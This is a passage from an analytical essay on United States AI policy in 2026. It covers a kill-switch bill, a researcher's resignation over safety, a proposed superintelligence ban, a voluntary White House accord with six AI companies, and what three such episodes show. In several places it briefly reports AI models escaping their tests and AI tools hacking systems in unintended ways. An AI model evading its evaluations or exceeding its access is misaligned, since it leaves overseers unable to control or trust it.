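| 10 September | Report of a safety bill by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Apparently not |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Unknown |
| By 4 December | Three major proposals in Congress for a federal AI regulator | Unknown |

The kill-switch bill is a good example of a response to demonstrated harm. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu promoted the bill again after the resignation, so a reader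 who saw only the September coverage might think Coxon's warning prompted it.

The strongest evidence for Coxon's influence concerns the bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the negotiations, his resignation largely motivated the bill. No public source on the 2023 policies credits a warning so directly. Cruz's participation makes the account more striking, because he had attacked Biden's order as a plan for censorship. The sources were anonymous, though, and politicians like to be seen responding to a widely read story. The sources expected the senators to introduce the bill within about a week and thought it the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections, but no such law followed.

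On 9 September OpenAI also asked congressional offices to pass "foundational" safety legislation, and its head of global affairs published a four-part strategy for national and international rules. OpenAI is unlikely to have devised all that overnight. The resignation may have affected when it spoke, but the summer's incidents and a wish for one national law probably shaped the strategy more.

### What the resignation added

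In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Several current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him that AI might cause human extinction. The July incidents had produced a bill and some letters, a much smaller response. Since no comparable new model came out that week, the surge in attention is good evidence that a warning can have an effect of its own.

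People had resigned from both companies over safety before, and Congress had mostly not responded. Coxon's argument was not new either. It probably had more effect this time because models had just escaped from their tests, which supported his claim that companies couldn't control what they were building.

Attention led to policy only slowly. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres instead. Many Democrats talked about 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council had invited Coxon to testify on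 5 October, while the council considered its own AI bills.

The campaigners' influence on content is clearest in the ban bill. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the version that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced later in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A hacked computer would not lead legislators to ban superintelligence without a further argument about where the technology is heading. In 2023 even Richard Blumenthal, who took the risk of extinction seriously, had dismissed a pause as unrealistic. Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for colleagues with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, both prominent in the warnings of 2023.

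By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff had proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release, an idea close to the licensing that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted in 2023. A separate discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the proposals had become law.

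### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after the resignation, Trump and the heads of several AI companies presented a one-page agreement at the White House. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire the evaluators by the end of the year.

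The accord's terms fit the summer's incidents better than they fit Coxon's complaint. He had objected to the race itself, and the companies agreed to nothing that would slow it. They did promise to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways" and to let auditors judge whether AI was working as its designers intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures. The resignation may still have affected the timing, because Trump was under more pressure in late September than in August.

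Trump had other reasons too. He wanted to look responsible and the companies wanted to keep building, and a promise of self-regulation suited both. Communities across the country were fighting new data centres weeks before the elections, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine days earlier found 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

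The accord also shows why the methods that worked for 2023 work less well here. When Biden's officials wrote about AI evading human control, no chatbot had done this, so the phrase suggested the campaigners' influence. By September 2026, two companies had reported models that escaped their tests. An official could now want auditors to check for such escapes after reading only the companies' announcements, so similar language is much weaker evidence of advocacy.

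### How much three episodes can settle

The mixed record is strong evidence against the claim that any striking jump in capability leads to safety policy, since one clear exception refutes a universal rule. It is much weaker evidence of how often such jumps fail to lead to it. Even if governments had tightened their rules all three times, that would have been weak support for the claim, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

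The episodes also differ in ways unrelated to the jump in capability. Biden's White House treated regulation as part of its job, while Trump's treated it as a burden to remove. Mythos might therefore have led to mandatory reports under Biden, but nobody can observe that outcome. Officials also focused on beating a rival after DeepSeek and on protecting banks after Mythos, and either president might have reacted differently to those two concerns.

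Later episodes also built on earlier ones. The American body that tested models in 2026 was the institute that Biden's administration had set up after Bletchley, under a new name. Without the events of 2023, Trump's officials would have had less to build on when Mythos appeared. By then, campaigners had three years of practice, better contacts in both parties and allies such as Bannon, and their opponents had learned to use "doomer" as an insult. A warning issued in 2026 therefore influenced policy differently from one issued in 2023, even when the words were nearly the same.
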